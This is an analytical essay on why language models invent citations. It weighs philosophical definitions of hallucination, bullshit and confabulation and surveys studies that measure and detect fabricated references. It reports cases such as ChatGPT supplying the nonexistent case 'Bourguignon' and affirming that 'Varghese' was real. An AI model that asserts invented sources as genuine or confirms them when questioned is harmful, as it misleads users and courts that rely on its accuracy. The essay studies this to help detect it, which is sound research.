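Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, compare a model with a ground-truth function f. For any string s, such as a question, f(s) is the only correct output. Let Mᵢ be a model that has trained on i examples of correct answers. The model hallucinates with respect to f if

for every i, there is some s such that Mᵢ(s) ≠ f(s)

This means that the model always gets at least one input wrong, however long it is trained. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, formally defines hallucination by the same condition. Strictly, the condition applies to models, not single outputs, but it is natural to call any output that differs from f(s) a hallucination.

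Xu and colleagues use the definition to prove that no model can avoid hallucination whatever the ground truth is. Take any collection of models that a program could list, and list all their trained states as N₀, N₁, N₂ and so on. List all possible strings as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Now choose f so that

f(sₖ) ≠ Nₖ(sₖ) for every k

Every state then gets at least one string wrong, and a similar construction gives each state infinitely many errors. The proof is valid, but it works by choosing a ground truth that disagrees with the models. The proof doesn't explain why ChatGPT printed *Bourguignon* instead of a real decision.

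Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, makes three objections. First, not every error is a hallucination, since some answers are merely out of date. Second, real inputs have a limited length, so there are only finitely many, and a model could in theory learn them all. Third, a question can have several good answers, and "I don't know" is an error under this definition whenever f specifies something else. The third objection matters most for citations, because many papers can answer a request for a source.

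Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, compare what a model's output says with what a well-informed person could have found out. Let q be a person's question, together with that person's background knowledge and goals. P_human(q) is the set of propositions that an idealized person could draw from reliable sources. P_AI(q) is the set of propositions that a human reader takes the output to express. A proposition p is a hallucination if

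p ∈ P_AI(q) and p ∉ P_human(q)

They call this a failure of entailment, though the formula concerns set membership. Suppose someone asks what plants need for photosynthesis, and the sources say light, carbon dioxide and water. The answer "light and carbon dioxide" is incomplete but contains no hallucination, while "light, carbon dioxide and soil" contains one. A refusal expresses no propositions, so it can't contain a hallucination.

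On this definition a hallucination can be true. If a support chatbot for the payment company Klarna correctly explains how to write some Python code, Floridi and colleagues count the answer as a failure, because Klarna's own documents don't support it. A false statement may also not be a hallucination, if the human sources contain the same mistake.

A third definition counts an output as a hallucination if neither the training data nor any documents supplied with the request support it. This is useful for checking a summary against the document it summarizes. It is harder to apply to a model answering from its weights, partly because "support" is vague. A model that prints "14159 + 26535 = 40694", an example Bowen Xu uses, has not hallucinated, even if nobody had ever written that down before. The data must therefore count as supporting at least some of what follows from it, but it is unclear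 how much.

### Three citations

Three examples show how these definitions differ. The first is *Bourguignon*. In the second, a user asks for a paper on some topic, and the model invents a title, authors and journal. By chance, a real paper that appeared after the model's training has exactly those details. In the third, a user asks for a short story about a detective who finds a clue in a law report, and the model makes up a citation for the report.

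*Bourguignon* is a hallucination on all three definitions, assuming that the training text did not mention such a decision.

The citation that matches by chance is harder to classify. On the first definition, it is correct only if f specifies that paper, although any other real paper on the topic would have served the user as well. Replacing f(s) with a set of acceptable outputs would solve this problem and make the citation correct. The citation is also not a hallucination on Floridi and colleagues' formula, because a person searching reliable sources could find the paper. However, they explain in a footnote that they mean output that the evidence available to the system does not warrant, and that such output may be true by accident. On that explanation the citation is a hallucination, so their formula and explanation seem inconsistent. It is also a hallucination on the third definition,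 since the paper was not in the training data.

The short story causes trouble for every definition. An imaginary law report has no single correct citation, so on the first definition almost anything the model prints is wrong. Floridi and colleagues leave it to the reader to decide what the output says, and their possible worlds include fictional ones, such as one containing the *Star Wars* planet Coruscant. If the reader takes the citation as part of the story, it is not a claim about real courts. But it may still be a claim about the story, and no source could have contained a detail the model had just made up. To avoid calling the detail a hallucination, Floridi and colleagues would have to expand P_human(q) to include whatever the user's request allows. The third definition would similarly have to count the request as support.

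| Definition | *Bourguignon* | Match by chance | Short story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs from f(s) | Hallucination | Not one if f specifies that paper | Hallucination, unless f specifies that exact text |
| Outside P_human(q) | Hallucination | Not one by the formula, but one if the evidence must warrant it | Not one if the request helps set the standard |
| Unsupported by data or documents | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination, unless the request counts as support |

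None of the definitions separates falsehood from failed reference. The sentence "*Park v. Kim* reversed the dismissal" is a false statement about a real decision, which upheld the dismissal, while "*Bourguignon* held that H" is about a decision that doesn't exist. Yet both sentences differ from the correct answer, go beyond what a careful person could find in the law reports, and lack any support.

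Floridi and colleagues' formula gives a strange result if Hodgson is right that a sentence with an empty name expresses no proposition. "*Bourguignon* held that H" would then add nothing to P_AI(q), so it would not count as a hallucination, just as a refusal does not. They could reply that P_AI(q) contains whatever a reader takes the output to say, and Lee took ChatGPT's answer to say that a court had decided such a case. That reply is reasonable, but the definition still wouldn't settle whether the name refers.

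Bowen Xu comes closer to the distinction by dividing hallucinations into two types. In false memorization, the output conflicts with something in the training data. In false generalization, the model extends a pattern to a new case and gets it wrong. If the training text included *Park v. Kim*, reversing its outcome would be false memorization, while *Bourguignon* looks more like false generalization from a pattern of New York case names. But these types concern the cause of an error, not whether the decision exists. A model could produce an empty name through false memorization by garbling the name of a decision in its training data. It could also make a false generalization about a real decision by guessing wrongly how the court ruled.

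### Whether hallucination comes from a lack of propositions

Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, looks for the cause of hallucination in how models represent what they print, and separates two problems. The truth source problem is that training text, users' messages and search results all contain errors, and nothing in them reliably marks which statements are true. The truth representation problem is that a model cannot internally represent a proposition as true or false.

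Solving one problem would not solve the other. A model trained only on true sentences could still recombine their words into false ones, and a model that represented propositions perfectly would still need a reliable source for which were true. Mácha attributes fabricated claims that appear nowhere in the training text to the representation problem. This seems right about *Bourguignon*, at least in that cleaner data would probably not have prevented it, since nobody is likely to have written that such a decision existed.

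Mácha argues that a system can avoid hallucination only if it can represent truth, and that it can represent truth only if it can represent propositions, which are the things that are true. Mácha uses "proposition" to mean a separate unit inside the model that has a truth value or a probability, that engineers can find and change without changing other units, and that something ties to the facts. Mácha finds no such units in current models, and cites an experiment in which De Cao and colleagues corrected a model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. After the correction, the model was less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia.

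The experiment shows that the model doesn't store its facts independently of one another, but not that it has no representation of them. Mácha allows that models represent simple propositions across a vast number of vectors. The complaint is that these representations interfere with each other.

A system probably also doesn't need to represent truth to avoid falsehood. A pocket calculator gives true answers without representing anything as true. A program that could only copy citations from a complete database of court decisions would never invent one. Representing propositions might be the best way to make a general-purpose chatbot reliable, but that is a weaker claim than the one Mácha defends.

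Mácha's main opponent is the philosopher David Chalmers, who proposes to explain AI systems by identifying the propositions they represent and their attitudes to them, such as treating one as probable. Chalmers doesn't assume that these systems are conscious. He suggests that the middle layers of a network store factual associations, and that training imperfectly rewards truth.

Mácha answers that the most probable next word is distinct from the true one, and that editing the middle layers damages other facts, as in the Moscow example. Mácha also says, mistakenly, that the middle layers arise during post-training. They are part of the network from the start, and pretraining sets their weights first.

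The deeper disagreement concerns Donald Davidson's account of interpretation, which Chalmers draws on. Davidson held that to work out what a speaker means and believes, an interpreter must assume that most of what the speaker says is true. He called this the principle of charity. According to Mácha, models hallucinate too pervasively for an interpreter to make this assumption. Chalmers points out that people give many wrong answers too, and that models are consistently right on many subjects. Mácha replies that a person's mistakes occur within a system of beliefs that the person can justify, whereas a model produces its true and false statements by the same statistical mechanism.

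Chalmers has the stronger argument about charity. Davidson's principle covers everything a speaker says, including the many mundane statements that nobody checks, and current models get most of those right. Even on bibliographic details, the search-equipped models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested were usually right. The point about a common mechanism is also weaker than it looks, since the same brain produces a person's true and false statements.

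As a remedy, Mácha proposes giving each simple proposition its own direction in the model's vector space, so that engineers could change one without disturbing the rest. Mácha presents this as a research program, and it is unclear whether anyone could build such a system. If somebody did, it might separate falsehood from failed reference. "*Park v. Kim* reversed the dismissal" would have an entry marked false, and "*Bourguignon* held that H" would have no entry. But a real decision that nobody had entered would have no entry either, so the system would still need a way to tell whether a decision does not exist or has not been entered.

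### Bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who pay attention to the truth because they want to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes his remark that bullshit "need not be false". Bullshitters misrepresent what they are doing, like a student who wants to sound well read without having done the reading.

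The blog post takes its title from a 2024 paper by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow. They define bullshit as any utterance produced with indifference to its truth, and divide it into two kinds:

- Hard bullshit also involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to.
- Soft bullshit involves no such intention.

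Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to say what is true. If it has some, those intentions come from a design meant to produce convincing text, not accurate text. The three authors recognize that the first half of this argument might also apply to a rock, which doesn't care about truth either. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like a series of statements.

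Hicks, Humphries and Slater are more cautious about whether ChatGPT produces hard bullshit. Developers built it to imitate human speech, and if one might treat that function as something like an intention to pass for an ordinary speaker, the program would be misleading people about its agenda by seeming to have one. They admit that this argument depends on controversial views about minds.

Their definition handles *Bourguignon* easily, but it doesn't distinguish a fabricated citation from a real one. ChatGPT generates both by predicting tokens, so on their view it was bullshitting even when it got a citation right. The citation that matches a real paper by chance is bullshit for the same reason. The citation in the short story apparently is too. This is a problem because novelists are also indifferent to whether their sentences are true, and nobody thinks that all novels are bullshit. The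 definition needs to be limited to utterances presented as fact.

Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, offers a definition that does this. For Fisher, a model bullshits when it answers a request for facts with content it has not first assessed for truth. Models can do this, but developers can prevent it with suitable guardrails. A legal assistant that looked up each case in a database before printing its name would not be bullshitting about whether the case existed, even if it sometimes made mistakes. The short story is not bullshit, because the user did not ask for facts. The citation that matches by chance is still bullshit, which seems correct, since it was right only by luck.

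Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that Fisher and other critics have not fully answered Hicks, Humphries and Slater on their own terms. Routledge considers their use of Frankfurt's idea incoherent in its broader aims, and turns instead to philosophical theories of artifact function. In a shorter article, *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), Routledge asks for concepts that apply to particular kinds of bad output rather than to all output. One could, for example, define bullshit by flaws in the text. That definition would distinguish a list of five invented articles from a list of five real ones without requiring anyone to decide what a model cares about.

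Developers reward correct answers in post-training, so indifference to truth only roughly describes current training. Given Kalai and colleagues' point about tests, a student guessing in an exam is a better comparison for *Bourguignon* than Frankfurt's bullshitter. The student would like to be right but loses nothing by being wrong. The comparison concerns incentives and doesn't show that ChatGPT wants anything.

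Hicks, Humphries and Slater also consider whether the bullshitter is the person who uses the program, such as a student who submits a generated essay without caring whether it is accurate. Lee is not a clear example, because she seems to have believed that her rule was correct and that the case existed. Still, lawyers who cite a decision normally imply that they have read it, and Lee could not have read a case that did not exist. Her brief therefore gave a wrong impression of the research behind it, which is close to what Frankfurt meant by bullshit. But nothing in her account suggests that she intended to mislead the court.

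### Confabulation and other mental terms

Some writers prefer the word "confabulation". In psychology, to confabulate is to fill a gap in memory with something invented, without intending to deceive. Unlike "hallucination", the word doesn't suggest that a chatbot perceives things. Mácha, who keeps "hallucination" only because it is customary, adds that hallucinations are rare in healthy people, so the term makes a basic feature of language models sound like an occasional fault.

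Hicks, Humphries and Slater object that "confabulation" also implies that something exceptional happens when the output is false. In their view the process is the same every time, and ChatGPT has no memory with gaps to fill. They are right that a model samples one token after another whether or not the case it cites exists. But something inside the model could still differ between the two situations, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

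"Confabulation" does have the advantage of describing how someone arrived at a statement rather than whether it is correct, since a person who confabulates may happen to say something true. The word therefore covers both *Bourguignon* and the chance match, but not a misreport of *Park v. Kim* that came from an erroneous article in the training text. Grouping statements this way is more useful for preventing fabrication than grouping them by truth alone.

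The philosophers Markus Pantsar and Regina Fabry reject all these mental metaphors. We lose very little by giving them up when we describe fabricated sources. "The model produced a citation that matches no work" describes what happened without attributing perceptions, memories or attitudes to anything. But this description leaves open how readers should take the text, which the metaphors were meant to explain.

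### Chatbots as characters in a game

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that readers treat the text as part of a game of make-believe. Mallory accepts, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye later would, that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless on most theories of meaning, but holds that it has meaning within the game, where the user imagines a character speaking. The program is not that character, just as the body of an actor playing Julius Caesar is not Caesar.

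The account relies on Kendall Walton's theory of fiction. In Walton's sense, something is fictional if people are supposed to imagine it in some game. Props are the objects that determine what they should imagine. A child's doll is a prop, and so is a banana that an actor uses as a dagger, even if the farmer who grew it never intended this. Walton even allows that if cracks in a rock spelled out a story about three bears, people could enjoy it as a story although nobody wrote it. So text from a system without intentions can also be a prop.

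People can also use make-believe to learn about the real world. If someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, the listener imagines Italy as a boot to find a real place. Walton calls such games prop-oriented, in contrast to content-oriented games, where people are interested in what they imagine. Mallory thinks people play a prop-oriented game when they want information from a chatbot, as they do when they "ask" a calculator for a sum.

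Mallory's main evidence is that the alternative seems to be mass delusion. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary knew that it was only a program, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory thinks she was more like someone who cries when a character dies in a play but knows that nobody has really died.

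This is a sensible account of the secretary, but there are options besides delusion and make-believe. Someone can read a train time on an automatic display without believing or imagining that anybody is speaking. If Stone and Stojnić are right that chatbots' words have their ordinary meanings, users can read them the same way. Mallory's argument depends on the output being literally meaningless. The philosophers Stacie Friend and Kris Goffin have also questioned make-believe accounts of chatbots.

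Lee believed that *Bourguignon* existed rather than pretending that it did, which seems to count against Mallory. But people can take part in a pretense without being conscious of it. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies*, compare the user of a chatbot to someone told to look up from Orion's belt. That person finds the right part of the sky without thinking about a Greek hunter, and would admit, if asked, that no hunter is there.

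Mallory's game involves pretending that somebody is speaking, not that what the speaker says is true. In Lee's game, a character told her as a matter of fact that a New York court had decided *Bourguignon*. The game was about real New York law, so the character's statement was wrong. A broken calculator that displays "3" after someone enters 1 + 1 likewise gives a wrong answer in the game of asking it for sums. Mallory's theory therefore makes the speaker fictional but leaves the speaker's claims open to correction, so it doesn't turn a fabricated decision into something like Sherlock Holmes.

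Make-believe is less useful when a user complains about a fabrication and the chatbot apologizes. When a user wrote that a wrong answer had cost $130, Microsoft's Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that". Magnus and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that people can learn about the world by treating a chatbot's statements as a speaker's, but they deny that anything similar works for apologies. Apologizing is something a speaker does, so pretending that a chatbot has apologized only adds to what the user imagines about the chatbot. The user learns nothing about the law, and nobody has taken responsibility for the invented case.

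### Invented books and invented cases

When a novelist invents a book, writer and reader share a pretense that it exists. Lee and the Second Circuit shared no such pretense about *Bourguignon*. This difference could lie in the text, in whoever or whatever produced it, or in the reader.

The citation alone can't determine whether it is fiction or falsehood. A legal thriller could print "114 A.D.3d 947 (3d Dep't 2014)" after the same case name and contain no false statement of law. The surrounding text is a better guide, since a novel is usually labeled as one, but even that isn't decisive. In 1936 Jorge Luis Borges published "The Approach to Al-Mu'tasim", a review of a novel that did not exist, in a book of essays. It had the form of an ordinary review, and Borges later recalled that a friend had ordered the novel from London.

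In human cases, the difference seems to depend on the writer. Borges wrote his sentences as a trick, but a reviewer who had confused two novels could have written the same ones by mistake, and a novelist could have written them to invite readers to imagine something. It is harder to distinguish in this way between a language model that invents a legal case for a story and one that invents a case for a brief. Both generate tokens from a prompt, and if models have no intentions, neither is inviting anyone to do anything. However, the prompts differ, and a person wrote them.

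Readers' attitudes alone can't settle the matter either. Borges's friend believed that the novel existed, but that belief did not turn the review into an honest report. Similarly, a judge who read Lee's brief as a comic story would not have made it one. Mallory allows that people can mistake fiction for fact and fact for fiction, which would be impossible if each reader's attitude decided which it was.

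The best explanation is that an invented citation counts as fiction or falsehood depending on what people are using the text to do, as far as they have made this clear to each other. A user who asks for a story sets up a pretense before the model produces any text, and the model need not share it. When a user asks for legal authority, a case name is supposed to refer to a real case. This also explains how a citation's status can change when someone uses it in a different setting. If a lawyer found online a law report invented for a detective story and cited it to a court, the same words would become part of a false claim about the law.

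Some requests leave it unclear whether the user wants fiction. A user who writes "Act as a New York lawyer and write a reply brief for this client" could be asking the model to play a part, in which case invented decisions might be acceptable, or could intend to file the result. The model's output might be the same either way, and unless the user or the answer makes this clear, a later reader cannot tell whether the cases in it are supposed to exist.

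## What models register about whether a source exists

A language model generates real and invented citations in the same way, by sampling tokens. Even so, researchers have found that its answers can vary more when the source is invented, and that its internal state can differ. These differences are large enough to help catch fabrications, but most seem to reflect how familiar a name is, which is only a rough guide to whether anything by that name exists.

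### Asking the same model again

The simplest check is to ask the model. In *Mata v. Avianca*, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it answered yes. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested more careful versions of this check in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They drew 200 computer science topics at random from a standard classification and asked each of six models for five existing works on each topic, or 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as invented if a Bing search for the exact title found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99 of them.

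GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and GPT-3 73.6%, while three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 invented between 66.2% and 76.7%. These models are several generations old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The more lasting result concerns two ways of questioning a model about a title it has produced:

- A direct question asks whether the work exists. The researchers asked it ten times and used the share of "yes" answers as the score.
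- An indirect question asks who wrote the work. They asked it three times in separate sessions and had the model estimate how far the lists of names overlapped.

The indirect method borrows from police work, where detectives interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. In one example, a model was asked twice who wrote "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" and gave two lists with no name in common.

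Agrawal and colleagues measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen real title gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invented one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. On GPT-4, the indirect method scored 0.878 and the best wording of the direct question scored 0.887. The indirect method did better than the direct one on ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and averaging the two methods worked best on every model. Neither method was very useful on GPT-3 or the smaller Llama 2 models.

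The researchers conclude that a model can in this sense be said to "know" when it is hallucinating a reference, and that the fault may lie partly in how models generate text, not only in what they learn. The failures suggest the more limited conclusion that agreement measures how strongly the model associates a title with particular names. An invented title can have strong associations if it resembles a famous one. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and then, in all three sessions, attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. For the invented "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization", two of three answers named John Tukey, who wrote *Exploratory Data Analysis*. A model can also recognize the title of a real paper but have no record of who wrote it.

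### Comparing models with one another

Naser's 2026 audit extended the idea of agreement from one model to ten. The prompts covered 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Some asked for the most influential papers on a topic, some asked for recent advances, and others listed candidate papers and asked the model to choose five. Naser ran prompts three times to see whether the answers changed. The models' 15,150 responses contained 69,557 citations, and a program looked up each one in three scholarly databases. It scored the closest record from 0 to 100, weighting title similarity at 60% and authors and year at 20% each.

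Naser treated a citation as real if it scored at least 80 and as hallucinated otherwise. GPT-5-mini had the lowest hallucination rate at 11.4%, down from 45.3% for the older GPT-4o-mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest at 56.8%, up from 48.8% for the older Claude Haiku 3.5. The audit left out the largest models, and none of the ten models tested could search.

The rates also depend heavily on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 65, they run from 9.3% to 23.8%, because 58.3% of the "hallucinated" citations scored between 65 and 79. Most of these were probably corrupted citations of real papers, since GPT-4.1-mini searched the web for 75 of them and judged 71 to be genuine. Only 6.0% of the hallucinated citations, or about 2.5% of all citations, resembled nothing in the databases. This probably underestimates outright invention, because an invented title can share many words with a real one.

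Naser also had the models explain the same topics with the instruction "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references." None of the 3,030 answers contained a citation. Naser concludes that requests for citations induce fabrication and that models have no intrinsic tendency toward it, but the result mainly shows that the models followed the instruction. A better control would have asked for an explanation and left the models free to cite sources.

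The most useful findings concern agreement:

| Where the title appeared | Share that matched a real work |
|---|---|
| In one model's answers only | 16.5% |
| In two models' answers | 87.4% |
| In three or more models' answers | 95.6% |
| In one of three runs of a prompt on the same model | 28.6% |
| In two or three of the three runs | 88.9% |

This is probably because separate companies train their models on many of the same references to a real paper, whereas the details of an invented one depend more on random sampling. However, if the table includes the prompts that listed candidate papers, some of the agreement came from the list. Models can also agree on something that doesn't exist, like the 104 package names that all five of Churilov's models invented. About one in six of the titles that only one model gave was real, so discarding all such titles would also discard obscure but genuine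 work.

A method can be good at picking out invented sources without any information about which sources exist, so successful tests need careful interpretation. Naser trained a small program to separate real citations from hallucinated ones using only their form, such as the number of authors and the length of the journal's name. Hallucinated citations contained "et al." 5% of the time, compared with 22% for real ones. The program reached an AUC of 0.876, almost the same as GPT-4's when Agrawal and colleagues questioned it about its own titles, although the two tests used different citations, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

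### Famous papers and obscure ones

How well a model reproduces a citation depends a great deal on how often people have cited the work. Niimi used citation counts from Google Scholar as a rough measure of how often a paper occurs in the training text. For 81 of GPT-4.1's citations that matched real papers, Niimi scored the similarity between the generated record and the true one. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. Niimi then fitted an S-shaped curve, which is steepest where

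ln(citations) = 2.360 / 0.523 ≈ 4.51

or at about 90 citations. From around 1,248 citations, records tended to be nearly exact.

The lower figure comes from the fitted curve, and the upper one is the smallest count in a cluster of nearly perfect records. Papers with more citations than that were not always reproduced accurately. GPT-4.1 got the year, journal and pages wrong for a paper with 12,218 citations. It also produced "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which seems to merge the title of a famous paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues with those of later surveys. A well-known work can be hard to reproduce if other well-known works resemble it.

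Accuracy also differed between parts of a record. Titles and first authors became more accurate at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journals improved only at around 1,000 citations. Year accuracy had no detectable relation to citation count. Niimi suggests that GPT-4.1 usually estimates the year from when research on the topic was most active. Although the prompt invited the model to leave a field blank if unsure, the model often gave a wrong year. A single citation can therefore mix memorized details with guessed ones, and readers can't tell which are which from the text alone.

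Naser's audit supports this. Models hallucinated 74.1% of citations when asked for recent advances and 55.0% when asked for influential papers, and every model did worse on the recent ones. Both figures exceed the 41.7% for all citations, perhaps because that total includes the prompts that supplied lists. The rate was 26.6% for AI, which people discuss widely online, and 50.1% for structural engineering.

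### Facts that occur once

Kalai and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of why a model gets rare facts wrong. Suppose a training text contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Four give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three each give a different person's. The singleton rate is the number of facts that occur exactly once divided by the number of examples, here 3/10. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate the probability that the next birthday statement will be about someone new.

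Pretraining pushes a model to match such probabilities. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, just as a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated model of this text has to give about 30% of its probability to birthdays of people it has never encountered. Because it cannot tell the right dates from the wrong ones, almost all of that 30% will go to false statements.

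For N training examples, the theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, w is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. For birthdays, w is 364. If a fifth of 100 million examples are singletons and δ is zero, the bound is

0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.18

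so the model must make errors at least 18% of the time. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 0.118 and the bound drops to about 0.08. The theorem assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that the model has been through pretraining alone.

Invented publications are still hard to explain in this way, because most papers appear in the training text more than once. *Innovation*, a theoretical paper from 2026, adds to the difficulty by separating two consequences of Kalai and Vempala's analysis, whether a calibrated model has to hallucinate at all and how often it does. The rate of hallucination is roughly the share of facts missing from the training text, so if few publications are missing, a calibrated model should seldom invent one.

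Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another cause, since a model's weights have to store much more than bibliographies. Niimi's results fit this explanation better than the singleton argument, because GPT-4.1 tended to get the details of papers with 50 citations wrong, even though such papers must occur many times on the web. The singleton argument could apply more directly to court decisions such as *Bourguignon*, since a routine appeal might occur only once or twice in the training text, if at all.

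Lee's request may also have been a prompt that no true text could complete. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". If no New York court had decided the point about the minimum wage, the only good answer to Lee would have been that there was no such decision.

Kalai and colleagues also relate a model's errors in generating text to its errors in recognizing valid text. They consider a test that uses a pretrained model's own probabilities to sort strings into valid ones and errors, where half the strings are valid. Apart from small corrections, the model's error rate when it generates text is at least twice its error rate on this test. A model that sorted 10% of the strings wrongly would generate errors at least 20% of the time. This helps explain how a model can be fairly good at recognizing invented titles but still invent many, although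 the theorem doesn't strictly cover models like GPT-4 that have been through post-training.

### How scoring encourages guessing

Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise printed "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be badly calibrated as a model of human writing. Post-training could make a chatbot more likely to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, but common benchmarks discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

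They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with zero for "I don't know". If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of naming the right case. Under ordinary scoring it can expect 0.3 points for guessing and none for declining. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, and the expected score for guessing is

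0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6

The new rule would reward the model for declining, but training with it can help only if something inside the model varies with the model's chance of being right.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found something of this kind in two of Google's Gemma 2 models and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. They classed an item as known to a model if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest. The items in both groups were real, so the contrast was between what a model could and could not recall.

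As a model processes a name, each of its layers produces a vector. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that approximate such a vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ

Here x is the model's vector, b is a constant, each dⱼ is a direction, often called a feature, and aⱼ is its strength, which is zero for most features. Many features correspond to something people can recognize. The researchers compared how often each feature was active on known and on unknown names. The features that best separated the two groups across all four kinds of item were in the middle layers. One was active on "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

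A feature might go along with familiarity without affecting what the model prints. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues altered the features in a chat version of Gemma 2 2B and put 100 questions about unknown items to it:

| Change to the model | Effect on its answers |
|---|---|
| Strengthen the unknown-name feature | It declined almost every question |
| Strengthen the known-name feature | It declined slightly less often |
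| Remove the unknown-name direction from the weights | It declined much less often |

The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent an answer, while strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline a question about a famous player.

The researchers strengthened a feature by adding a vector about twice as long as the one already there. Adding this much shows what a feature can do, but not how much it affects the model in ordinary use. Removing the direction therefore gives better evidence that the model normally relies on it. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1.

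The experiments also suggest that the unknown-name feature interferes with recall as well as making the model more likely to decline to answer. When these models recall a fact, components called attention heads move information from the position of the name to the position where the answer begins. Some of these heads put less weight on the name when it is unknown. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced that weight even for known names, and strengthening the known-name feature increased it.

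The researchers first found the features in models that had only been pretrained. Ordinary text prediction was evidently enough to produce them, and post-training seems to have connected them with declining to answer.

The signal doesn't always affect the model's answer to a direct question. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an item, it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown ones, and altering the features changed this only slightly. Something similar may have happened when ChatGPT said *Varghese* was real, though nobody examined its internal state.

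### A default of declining to answer

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic described a related mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how features in the model influence one another, and finds a circuit that separates familiar from unfamiliar names. It works roughly as follows:

1. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default.
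2. A familiar name activates features for known entities.
3. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model gives an answer.

The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked about "Michael Batkin", a name the researchers had made up. When they activated the known-entity features or suppressed the "can't answer" features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess. As in the Gemma experiments, changing the familiarity signal was enough to produce an invented fact.

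The circuit can also misfire without interference. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, or to say that it didn't know. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a member of their team, the model declined. In their explanation, Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the default even though the model could not recall a paper of his.

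This error differs from *Bourguignon* because the person and the paper both exist. The connection between them was false, so a familiarity signal could be right about each and still provide no warning. The example also shows that a well-known name in a question may be risky, because it can suppress the default without supplying the fact the user wants.

The account rests on a few prompts to one model, but Ferrando and colleagues support it, having found much the same thing in other companies' models with different tools. All these models date from 2024, however, and current ones may have additional mechanisms. The available evidence on newer models concerns their answers. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 often gave no reference but still fabricated some of those it did give. A useful but unreliable signal would likely produce this pattern, though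 other mechanisms could too.

### Familiarity, existence and truth

Ferrando and colleagues tested their features on 283 real songs released after the models' training, and the songs tended to activate the unknown-name features. This is the clearest evidence that these features register familiarity rather than existence. They still carry some information about existence, because people write mostly about things that exist. Similarly, if an experienced librarian doesn't recognize a title, that is some evidence that there is no such book, though it is weaker for a new or obscure title.

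Other researchers have looked for a signal of truth by training a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input, to separate true statements from false ones or right answers from wrong ones. Ferrando and colleagues did something similar with a chat version of Gemma 2B. They excluded the questions the model declined and examined its internal state just before it answered the rest. One feature distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.732. In ordinary text, this feature was most active in passages about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. It therefore looks more like a signal of uncertainty than of falsehood.

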